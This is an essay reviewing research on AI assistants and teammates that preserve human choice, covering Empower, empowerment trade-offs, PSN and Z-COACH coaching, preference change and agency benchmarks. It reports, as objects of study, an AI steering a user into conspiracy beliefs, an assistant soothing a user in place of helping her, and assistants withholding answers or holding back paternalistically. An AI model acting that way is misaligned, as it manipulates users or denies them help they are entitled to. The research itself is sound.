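*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to fix where the assistant guessed wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

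The training data are finished programs. For each one, the method picks a random point and treats everything before it as what the programmer has written so far. A language model then estimates how likely each token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) was in the code that actually came next. The model is given only the earlier code, not the problem the program is meant to solve. The method multiplies the probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch of code for which the product stays above a threshold. The assistant is trained to write each of these stretches and then stop.

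Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4.

| Token | Probability | Product so far | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.855 | Yes |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.770 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.308 | No |

The assistant learns to stop after the third token. The first three tokens might be the routine opening of a loop, and the fourth might determine what the loop iterates over.

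Because the rule multiplies token probabilities, it also stops after a long run of fairly predictable tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product drops to 0.48 at the seventh, so the assistant learns to stop after the sixth even though the seventh is as predictable as the others. The rule therefore limits the length of suggestions as well as finding decisions.

The connection with empowerment comes from an inequality. If X is the next token and F is the text that follows later, then

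I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X)

A programmer's influence through the next token can't be greater than the uncertainty about that token. If the token is almost certain, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so an assistant that writes it takes almost nothing away. The method estimates the uncertainty very roughly, from how improbable the actual next token was.

### Eighteen programmers and two assistants

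Ellis and colleagues compared two assistants with 18 people. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. One was trained with Empower, while the other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Each person worked on a short Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. One of the two problems was to simulate a player walking across a grid with lava squares. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

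| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

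Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They still rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from either assistant. These averages imply that they accepted fewer of Empower's suggestions in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, though the preference for Empower probably isn't. With 18 people, the true share who prefer Empower could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 94%.

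The reason people preferred Empower is less clear. Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to its being an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more", leaving the decisions to the programmer. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, so people had less to read and fewer interruptions. An assistant with equally short and infrequent suggestions that stopped at arbitrary points might have been just as popular, but the study didn't include one.

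A further doubt is that the researchers used a much looser threshold for the study, about 0.06, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. With that threshold, the rule would have kept the fourth token in the example above, so the assistant would have chosen what to loop through. The assistant that people liked had therefore learned to keep writing past some quite uncertain steps.

### A simulated programmer

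Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. In this test the threshold was about 0.8, so the assistant stopped much sooner. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant's model | With Empower | With the best alternative |
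|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The alternatives included assistants trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens, so short suggestions alone don't explain these results. Empower roughly doubled the success rate on average compared with the assistant trained to write 20 tokens. The full results suggest that the average improvement given in the paper's abstract, 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way, is too high. It is close to the largest single gain, from 9.7% to 28.2%.

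These tests show that Empower helps a simulated programmer finish correct programs, but a simulated programmer has no wish to decide anything. Language models also wrote the training programs, so the choices the assistant learned to respect were not made by a human.

One of the researchers' measures even works against a partner who likes to write code. It gives a correct program a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

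and an incorrect one 0. If the programmer reads 400 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 tokens, the score is about 0.87. Every token the programmer writes lowers it. Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building experiment had the same limitation.

### Unpredictable steps that don't matter, and predictable ones that do

Empower treats uncertainty as a sign that a decision belongs to the human. The inequality implies that a token with little uncertainty has little influence, but a very uncertain token may also have little influence. For example, the wording of a code comment is hard to predict but usually has no effect on the code that follows. An assistant that stops there leaves the programmer a choice they may not want to make.

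Calculating empowerment more exactly would not fully solve this, because bits measure how much an action changes, not how much anyone cares about the change. Choosing between two equally likely names for a variable is worth up to one bit, and so is choosing between two designs for the whole program. Most of Gombolay's participants were happy to lose the considerable influence they had over who fetched which kit.

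The opposite problem is more serious for process preferences, since people often want to do predictable things themselves. In Gao and colleagues' obstacle task, once the way is clear, the partner will obviously walk over and pick up the coin. A teammate that followed Empower's rule would pick it up for them. The last line of a program that someone has struggled with all evening may be just as predictable, and it may be the line they most want to write. Empower suits a partner who wants to choose the plan and would happily skip the typing, but not one who wants to finish the task themselves.

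This will matter more if the method is extended, as Ellis and colleagues suggest, to agents that take an action automatically when the human would predictably have taken it. Unlike a programmer, who can ignore a suggestion, a player can't take back a coin that the teammate has already picked up. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only competitive programming problems, and that other kinds of code may need a better way of estimating what is predictable. Better estimates would help an assistant find the uncertain steps, but not the predictable ones that its partner still wants to take.

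### When more options are unwelcome

Methods that increase empowerment directly have a different weakness, because achieving a goal often means giving up options. Suppose a player wants to spend everything the team has on one all-out attack. That would leave the player with few options afterward, so a teammate that maximizes the player's empowerment has a reason to hold supplies back. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names this possible conflict between empowerment and a person's goal as perhaps the main risk of the approach.

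Ellis and colleagues argue that empowerment helps people quickly reach situations where they have many choices, which is useful to most people whatever they want. This is a good argument for helping a stranger or someone who is still exploring, but it is weaker once the partner has made up their mind. Du and colleagues take a more modest position and offer empowerment mainly for cases where the goal is hard to infer. An AI teammate could follow the same principle by keeping its partner's options open while it is unsure what they want and helping them commit once they have clearly chosen.

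Some people also don't want the options. In the money experiments, a minority put a negative value on control, so more choices would presumably burden them.

### Helping one person at another's expense

All these methods assume there is one person to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant has no instructions to help. In their simulations, a user and a bystander move around a small grid toward separate goals, and an assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers generated 400 random layouts and varied the assistant's abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

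| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment | When the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no motive to harm anyone. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed them because doing so would not have helped the user.

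The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these results look worse than they are. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so one that leaves the bystander alone can count as disempowering them. The percentages also measure only how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

The last row partly favors empowerment. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to work out. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

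Teammates differ somewhat from bystanders with separate goals, because weakening one member of a team may also hurt the person the assistant is trying to help. But two teammates can still want the same monster or the same final kill, and clearing the way for one may block the other.

In a preliminary experiment, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximize the user's and bystander's combined empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers say that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize, and that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic.

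A simple sum also ignores how the influence is divided. If each of two people can choose between two doors, they have 1 bit each and 2 bits in total. If one of them can choose among four doors and the other has only one, the total is still 2 bits. An assistant that maximizes the sum therefore rates the two arrangements equally, even though the person with one door would prefer the first.

Letting one human on the team decide doesn't guarantee a fairer result. Gombolay and colleagues concluded that people who assign the work may monopolize a robot that fetches parts, leaving the other human less of its time. They add that their participants may simply not have known how best to use the robot.

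## Helping in a way that teaches

Empowerment measures what a person can bring about while an assistant is present. Someone who wants to learn cares more about what they can do after it is gone, and help that increases their empowerment can leave them less able to work alone. If a coding assistant writes the routine opening of every loop, an experienced programmer loses almost nothing, but a beginner may never learn to write one.

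The education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call this the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* explains that students who get little help have to work things out for themselves, which is good for learning, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. More help gives them information they would never have come up with, but they may pay less attention or fail to form lasting memories.

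Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player lands a difficult jump 40% of the time. A teammate can carry them across, which works 95% of the time and teaches them nothing, or coach them, which gets them across 70% of the time today and raises their solo success rate to 50%. On average, carrying adds 0.25 successful jumps today, while coaching adds 0.10 each time the player later jumps alone, so coaching produces more successful jumps in total from the third solo jump onward. An agent trained on the score of its own matches gets no reward for those later jumps, so it will carry the player every time. If the player will never have to jump alone, carrying produces more successful jumps, and the only reason to coach is that the player wants to be able to make the jump.

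The right amount of help also changes as someone improves. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, point to the benefits of adaptive fading, in which a student first studies fully worked examples and then fills in more of the steps as they get better. Giving students a hint button often isn't enough, because many don't press it even after several mistakes, and others click through all the hints to get the answer.

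A tutor has an easier job than a teammate in one respect, because nothing else depends on the exercise. A student who gets an algebra problem wrong can try another, but a teammate that lets its partner fail may lose the match for the whole team. A teammate also acts in the same situation as its partner, so it can take away the partner's practice just by doing its own job well. And unlike someone who goes to a tutor to learn, the partner may only want to win.

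### Finding the skill a driver is ready to learn

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A skill in that gap is a good one to teach next. Games that adjust their difficulty to keep players entertained usually measure only how often players succeed, so they can't distinguish a skill a player could manage with a little help from one still far beyond them.

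In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) measured the gap by having people drive with and without help. Their method, Z-COACH, uses shared autonomy, the blending of human and machine commands also used with robot arms. Novices used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car around a copy of a two-mile California racetrack. On assisted laps, the computer supplied 80% of the steering, throttle and braking, based on laps by an experienced racer.

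Z-COACH divides the track into sections and calculates a score for each skill z:

zpd(z) = Σ pᵢ(z) × (assisted score on section i − unassisted score on section i)

Here pᵢ(z) is the probability that section i calls for that skill, and the scores measure how closely the driving matches the expert's. Suppose the track has only two sections, a sharp bend and the way out of it. The bend calls for steering with probability 0.8 and throttle with probability 0.2, and help improves a driver's score there by 5 points. The way out calls for steering with probability 0.1 and throttle with probability 0.9, and help improves the score there by 20 points. Steering then gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, and throttle gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so this driver should practice throttle.

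During practice, the computer keeps 80% of the control over two inputs and leaves the third entirely to the driver. Someone working on throttle therefore gets help with steering and braking, and the computer holds back only on the pedal they are learning to use.

To check whether Z-COACH picked sensible skills, the researchers hired a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 drivers and rank what each should work on first. For the ten who had received strong help, Z-COACH's choices matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. They matched significantly less often when the researchers left out the assisted laps. The test was small, with ten drivers and one coach, but it supports the idea that watching someone drive with help reveals more than only watching them drive alone. The coach thought most drivers should work on throttle before practicing braking, and put braking first for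 only two of the 20. A coach who chose each driver's worst skill might have ranked them differently.

The researchers then randomly assigned another 30 people to practice for five minutes, either alone or with Z-COACH. Everyone drove without help before and after.

| Average change in unassisted driving | Practiced alone | Practiced with Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 seconds faster | 29 seconds faster |
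| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |
| Jerkiness | 2.1 higher | 6.6 lower |
| Laps finished within three minutes | Up 7 percentage points | Up 28 percentage points |

The first three differences between the groups are statistically significant, and the fourth could be due to chance. These are large gains for five minutes of practice. But Z-COACH also told drivers which skill to practice, while people practicing alone had to work that out themselves. No group practiced a skill chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right one.

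Drivers found the coaching significantly more challenging than the assisted laps, in which the computer did most of the driving, but not clearly more or less helpful. One driver whose coaching targeted steering didn't feel "like I was better when doing it" and noticed the improvement only afterward. A developer choosing between the two by how helpful people said they were would have had little reason to pick the coaching, which was designed to teach.

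### Steering learners toward useful difficulties

Z-COACH chooses a skill and then sets aside time to practice it, but a teammate usually has to teach while the work goes on. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, called PSN. PSN is meant to help the learner perform safely and well while the computer is helping, and get better over time at performing without it.

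Ordinary shared autonomy often fails to teach because learners can't tell which part of a good result was theirs. For example, if a car silently corrects a learner driver's steering, the driver can't tell how well they steered.

PSN estimates how much a learner can gain from being in a given situation s, which the researchers call its learnability:

learnability(s) = E[R | with help, starting from s] − E[R | alone, starting from s]

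R is the reward for doing the task well, and E is the average over many attempts. The table gives invented rewards out of 100 for a novice racer.

| Situation | With help | Alone | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a straight | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Entering a bend slightly too wide | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Sliding off the track at high speed | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The learner has the most to gain on the wide bend. The straight is too easy to teach much, and once the car is sliding off the track, even help makes little difference. PSN rescales the learnability scores to between 0 and 1, then scores several paths the car could take, weighting average learnability and task reward equally. If the ideal line has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, it scores 0.55. A slightly wide line with 0.7 for both scores 0.7, so PSN nudges the driver wide even though the ideal line is faster.

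PSN also helps less where there is more to learn. It multiplies the computer's usual share of control by 1 minus the learnability, so at a learnability of 0.75, a share of 80% drops to 20%. The learner then does most of the driving in the bend and can see what their own steering does.

The estimate becomes unreliable if the helper is too good. A computer that drove perfectly from any situation would score 100 with help everywhere, even in the slide. Learnability would then be highest wherever the learner is worst, and PSN would direct them to situations that are far too hard for them. The help has to be limited enough to fail when a situation is too hard. The professional coach's agreement with Z-COACH suggests that an 80% share isn't too much on that racetrack, but developers would have to check this for each new task.

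Srivastava and colleagues first tried PSN with simulated students learning to land a spacecraft. Those who trained with it landed better on their own than those who trained with older kinds of help or none. The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students. Thirty raced around the track and 30 practiced parallel parking. In each group, ten used PSN, ten used ordinary shared autonomy and ten practiced alone.

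| Result | PSN compared with ordinary shared autonomy | PSN compared with practicing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in unassisted lap time | About five times as large | Smaller |
| Improvement in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but possibly by chance | Larger |
| Collisions while practicing racing | Similarly few | Half as many or fewer |
| Improvement in parking time from an unfamiliar angle | More than seven times as large | Larger |
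| Collisions while practicing parking | More | Fewer |

The sevenfold gain the researchers highlight applies only to parking from an angle people hadn't practiced. From the familiar angle, most differences were too small to be sure of. The multiple is also large partly because people learned so little from ordinary shared autonomy, and even a modest gain is many times larger than one close to zero.

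People who practiced racing alone improved their lap times significantly more than those who used PSN. The researchers suggest that the solo group fixated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving, such as smooth control. That may be true, but participants had been told to aim for speed. The result suggests that practicing alone may be the best way to learn when crashing has no real consequences, as in most video games. PSN is more useful when mistakes have serious consequences, either because the car is real or because three other people are relying on the player to survive.

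PSN is also only partly personalized. In the experiments with people, its estimates of learnability came from earlier recordings of other novices and stayed fixed throughout, though they did vary with the learner's position and speed. The researchers present PSN as a way to reduce skill atrophy (the loss of skills through reliance on AI), but their participants were beginners tested right after practicing. The experiments show that people can learn while getting help, but they didn't test whether experts would keep their skills after a year of it.

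The researchers suggest extending the method to programming, where an assistant could write a single token, a line or a whole function. Such an assistant would differ from Empower, which stops where the next step is unpredictable. If a beginner can write loops only with a hint, an assistant that teaches should stop at a loop, even a predictable one.

### When a partner asks for the answer

The people in these experiments knew they were there to improve. Other partners may want to learn in general but not at a particular moment. A student might tell an assistant on Monday that they want to learn to program, then write at midnight on Thursday, "Just give me the code." Giving them the code does what they want now, but they may regret it when they take the exam.

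In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude, its general-purpose assistant, to behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept people relying on Claude in ways those people "would endorse on reflection." Someone who needs a working program may not want to learn how to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with Claude just providing it. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

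OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names human agency as one of five values behind the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The student's request at midnight is one such situation, but agency is a reason both to teach the student, which helps them understand and act for themselves, and to hand over the code, which respects their choice.

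In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

The math tutor in OpenAI's 2024 draft is an easier case because the developer has already decided how it should help. OpenAI specified that a developer's instructions take precedence over a user's when they conflict, so a ninth grader who begs for the solution still gets a hint. This makes sense in a classroom, where a teacher is entitled to decide that students should do their own algebra. An adult playing a game has no teacher, and a developer would need a better reason to make the same decision for them.

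"On reflection" is also hard to apply, because a teammate can't observe what its partner would think in a calmer moment. But it can look for evidence, such as what the student said on Monday or an exam next week that they have to take without the assistant. If they only need a script to rename their vacation photos, they will probably never regret skipping the lesson. The teammate could also ask in advance, when the student isn't tired or in a hurry: "If you ask me for the answer later, should I try a hint first?"

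### Is this any of the teammate's business?

Many people would find this presumptuous. An adult who asks for an answer has decided what help they want, and a teammate that gives a lesson instead, or refuses to help until they have tried it themselves, treats them like a child. The AI's guess about what someone would want on reflection may also really be its developers' opinion about what is good for people, such as the view that everybody should always be improving themselves.

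Askell and Carlsmith share some of this concern. They don't want Claude to be condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions, or to give watered-down help without telling the user why. An assistant that pretends not to know the answer so that the student has to find it would do both.

The objection is right about partners who have never asked to learn anything. The teammate should do what they ask, perhaps with an offer to explain. The objection is much weaker when a student asked for lessons on Monday, because both wishes are the student's own and a teammate that follows the latest one is still choosing between them. A personal trainer who let clients stop as soon as an exercise got hard would likewise be respecting that decision by ignoring their earlier decision to train.

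That still doesn't justify refusing. The teammate could remind the student of what they said, offer one hint, and hand over the code if they ask again. The hint may be all the student needs, and if the teammate has misjudged them, they lose a few seconds.

Consent matters more when the teaching is physical and the learner can't see it. PSN is designed to steer a driver onto a slower line that is harder to handle, which is fine for someone who has come to learn racing. It would be unacceptable in a car taking someone to work, even if it made them a better driver. There may be good safety reasons to keep drivers in practice whether they like it or not, since they might have to take over when the automation fails, but those reasons are separate from what the driver wants.

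People's later gratitude, which defenders of teaching are also often tempted to cite, is a poor justification by itself, because the teaching may produce that gratitude.

### Teaching changes what the partner wants

A teammate that teaches can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. A player who has always let a companion do the fighting may start to enjoy fighting once they get good at it, and then resent the companion for taking kills they used to be happy to leave to it.

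Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which the AI's actions can change the human's reward parameters, θ. It describes what happens next as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's wishes become θ′, given the current situation s, the current wishes θ and the AI's action a. In the original assistance game, the AI could only find out what θ was.

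In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the idea at first and rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing +100. His ratings total 0 after two showings and +100 after three, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him.

The same numbers could describe piano lessons for someone who hates the first lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story this way, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence seem desirable. So we can't tell a good teacher from a manipulator by the ratings alone. In Bob's case, people object to how his mind changed and what it changed to, and the model includes neither.

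They compare eight ways to decide which version of a person an AI should serve, and find problems with all of them. The table applies five of the eight to a player who now wants the companion to do the fighting but would come to enjoy fighting if the companion taught them.

| Wishes that count | What the companion does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those the player had at the start | Keeps doing the fighting | It goes on even if the player comes to want a turn |
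| Those the player has at each moment | Teaches if later enjoyment outweighs early annoyance | It could earn just as much by making the player content to watch |
| Those the player has at the end | Anything that ends with a satisfied player | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the player would have had without the companion | Teaches only if the player would have come to want it anyway | It can't help anyone develop a taste they wouldn't have developed alone |
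| All the wishes the player could come to have | Acts only if none of them would make doing nothing preferable | It will often do nothing |

The other three approaches have drawbacks. Considering only the next moment makes it difficult to teach anything that takes time. Forbidding any influence on the person's wishes rules out most teaching. Choosing one set of wishes as the correct one is paternalistic unless the person chooses it.

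The problem in the second row is probably the most serious for commercial products. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant whose user, Alice, has asked for help eating healthily. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she is truly satisfied. A game companion could similarly do most of the fighting while telling the player how much they are improving. The player would enjoy this more than being coached, at least for a while, and a developer who measured only satisfaction would see nothing wrong.

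The rule in the last row is too strict to follow literally, because the student at midnight on Thursday is one version of the student and would veto the lesson. But the idea behind it is useful. If someone asks to learn, is willing to continue while it is difficult, and is glad afterward, they supported the teaching both before and after it changed them. A player whose companion nagged them into practicing, and who later came to like it, supported it only afterward.

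Even a sincere request can turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that acted only on his original wish would keep encouraging him to write. Similarly, a player might ask for training to compete at the highest level, then discover that they preferred playing badly with friends. A companion that teaches should therefore check occasionally whether its partner still wants the lessons, and make it easy to stop.

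The companion should also expect its partner's other wishes to change in a predictable direction. After ten hours of sword lessons, a player is probably more likely than before to want to handle the next fight themselves, so the companion should start leaving some of those fights to them without waiting for a complaint. Giving old evidence less weight, as suggested earlier for changeable moods, would only return the companion to its original guess about players in general.

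## Checking whether a teammate respects these preferences

A developer who has trained a teammate to leave things to its partner still has to check whether it does so for the partners who want it to. The team's score can't show this, and neither can play time, which rises for many reasons. Researchers have several better measures, but a teammate can do well on each of them while ignoring what its partner wants.

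### What the usual measures can miss

A forced choice between two teammates makes people weigh everything they liked and disliked. But somebody who disliked both still has to pick one, and an even split can mean either that nobody cares or that half the people strongly prefer one teammate and half strongly prefer the other. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, participants also explained their choices in their own words, and most of the explanations concerned teamwork. Comments like these can show that a group is divided when the percentages alone can't.

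After a game, players can rate specific things, such as who made the important moves, but they rate from memory, and a win may raise their ratings. Siu and colleagues partly avoided these problems in Hanabi with a button for marking questionable moves during play. A similar button labeled "I wanted to do that" would let players record preferences about how to play as they come up, at least when they have a hand free.

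Researchers can also let people decide whether to play with an agent again. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), 301 people played one round of a coin-collecting game with one of four agents, then chose to play the next round with the same agent or alone. People were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm, but its perceived competence had no clear effect. Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the person's score did.

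However, people may choose to play with an agent again because it is easy to take advantage of. The players in that game have separate scores and can take each other's coins. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one participant took an agent's coins "because it was easy", and another thought a cautious agent seemed "easy to pick on". Other people may decline another round because they like playing alone, even if the agent was considerate.

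Counting who makes the key decisions comes closer to measuring the preference, but the result depends on which decisions count. If a player gets 8 of the team's 10 kills and the companion chooses all three routes, the player's share is 80% of the kills, none of the routes and 62% of the two combined. The combined figure doesn't show whether a player who cares only about kills, or only about routes, got what they wanted. Wheeler and colleagues suggest letting users control execution, collaboration, leadership and authority separately, and researchers could measure them separately too. Researchers could also ask partners before play which decisions they want to make themselves, and count only those.

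Even then, a person can make a decision without having much control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that someone who keeps the final choice over whether to use an AI's work doesn't necessarily control what that work does. A player who approves every plan the companion proposes makes every final decision, but may not have contributed any ideas. A person can also have control without making each decision, as Yang and colleagues found with robots that people had programmed to act alone.

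If a partner wants to learn, researchers can measure how well that partner later plays without the teammate, compared with people who practiced alone. This measure doesn't show whether the partner wanted to be taught, and it is irrelevant for someone who only wanted to win.

### Two questionnaires about working with an AI

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* presents two questionnaires that give researchers a standard way to ask about cooperation. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how good a partner the AI seemed during one task. Its 15 statements are based on eight traits that earlier researchers had attributed to good partners in joint work, such as reliability and openness to direction. People rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree with each statement, for example that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve."

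The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether people felt part of a team. Of its nine statements, three are about the team as a whole, three about the person's own contribution and support, and three about the partner's.

The researchers tried the scales with 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a bot that follows rules based on human play, and a bot trained by reinforcement learning. In another, 182 people checked articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 electric car drivers answered questions about Tesla's trip planner. The researchers used only the cooperativity scale in that study because the planner does too little on its own initiative to be a teammate.

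To validate the scales, the researchers checked whether people answered related statements consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 for perfectly consistent answers and is considered good from about 0.8. It averaged 0.93 for cooperativity and 0.88 for the whole teaming scale, but only 0.55 for the three statements about the person's own contribution.

The researchers also checked whether the scales could distinguish better partners from worse ones. They expected the students to rate the human partner highest and the learning bot lowest.

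| Average rating, 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based bot | Learning bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| One's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Most ratings followed the expected order, but people rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. The researchers suspect that people see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, although Hanabi also gives players little choice about cooperating. If self-image explains the result, a player whose teammate takes over may still report contributing a lot, so researchers shouldn't rely on these three statements to detect a domineering teammate.

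It is also uncertain how a teammate that wins everything alone would score on the cooperativity scale. Its competence might raise its score, since ratings were closely related to how competent the partner seemed (an average correlation of 0.74), but none of the three studies included such a teammate. The closest was a version of the chatbot that corrected errors as asked but also simplified the text, which the user hadn't wanted.

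The researchers dropped one of the 15 cooperativity statements because it fitted poorly with the rest and people were unsure how to answer it. The statement was about whether the partner could recognize that the two of them "had different approaches to achieving the goal", so it was one of the closest to a preference about how to play. It might work better in a game where partners can visibly disagree about who should do what.

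### HumanAgencyBench

Developers can test conversational assistants on a much larger scale if language models play the users and grade the replies. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *HumanAgencyBench* to test six behaviors that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. The table shows the average scores of 25 models released up to August 2025.

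| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for advice but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Asks about a choice between an unusual personal value and a practical benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision for them | 39.2% |
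| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance toward an answer, but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Treats the AI like a friend, mentor or other close contact | 33.0% |

For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers selected 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. Another model, o3, then graded each assistant's replies by starting at 10 points and subtracting points for each fault. In Encourage Learning, a reply loses 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for giving a method that leaves the user nothing to work out, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. A reply with all three faults would lose 16 points, so it gets the minimum score of 0.

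To check the grader, o3, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human grade was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 predicts the average opinion better than one person does, but people disagree so much that the average may not mean much. The researchers tended to side with o3 when its grades differed from people's, but they had also written its grading rules.

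Anthropic's models supported agency most overall. They averaged 59.5% on Defer Important Decisions, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on Avoid Value Manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest on Encourage Learning, at 62.0%. The typical reply in those tests explained the solution step by step and then gave the answer, although the user had asked not to be told.

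Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.2%. The other six, which included models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, scored between 30.9% and 41.6%. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026.

A model can score high without adapting to what people want. In Encourage Learning, the user asks not to be given the answer, so the model only has to follow an instruction. In Defer Important Decisions, the user pleads for a decision, and the model loses points for making it. A model that always held back would do well on both. None of the six behaviors covers a user who wants an answer and should get one. The researchers had planned to test whether models follow tedious but harmless instructions, which would have partly filled this gap, but they found the test hard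 to automate realistically. They also warn developers not to treat the scores as a target, and acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question.

The same problem affects an experiment that tested the nine models under two opposite instructions, either to support the user's autonomy or to follow requests directly and efficiently. Every model scored higher with the autonomy instruction, by 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points. But o3 graded both sets of replies by the same rules, so a model lost points if it followed the instruction to be more direct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed least. It may protect users' agency reliably, or it may be slow to adapt to someone who wants a different kind of help.

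### How well simulated users stand in for people

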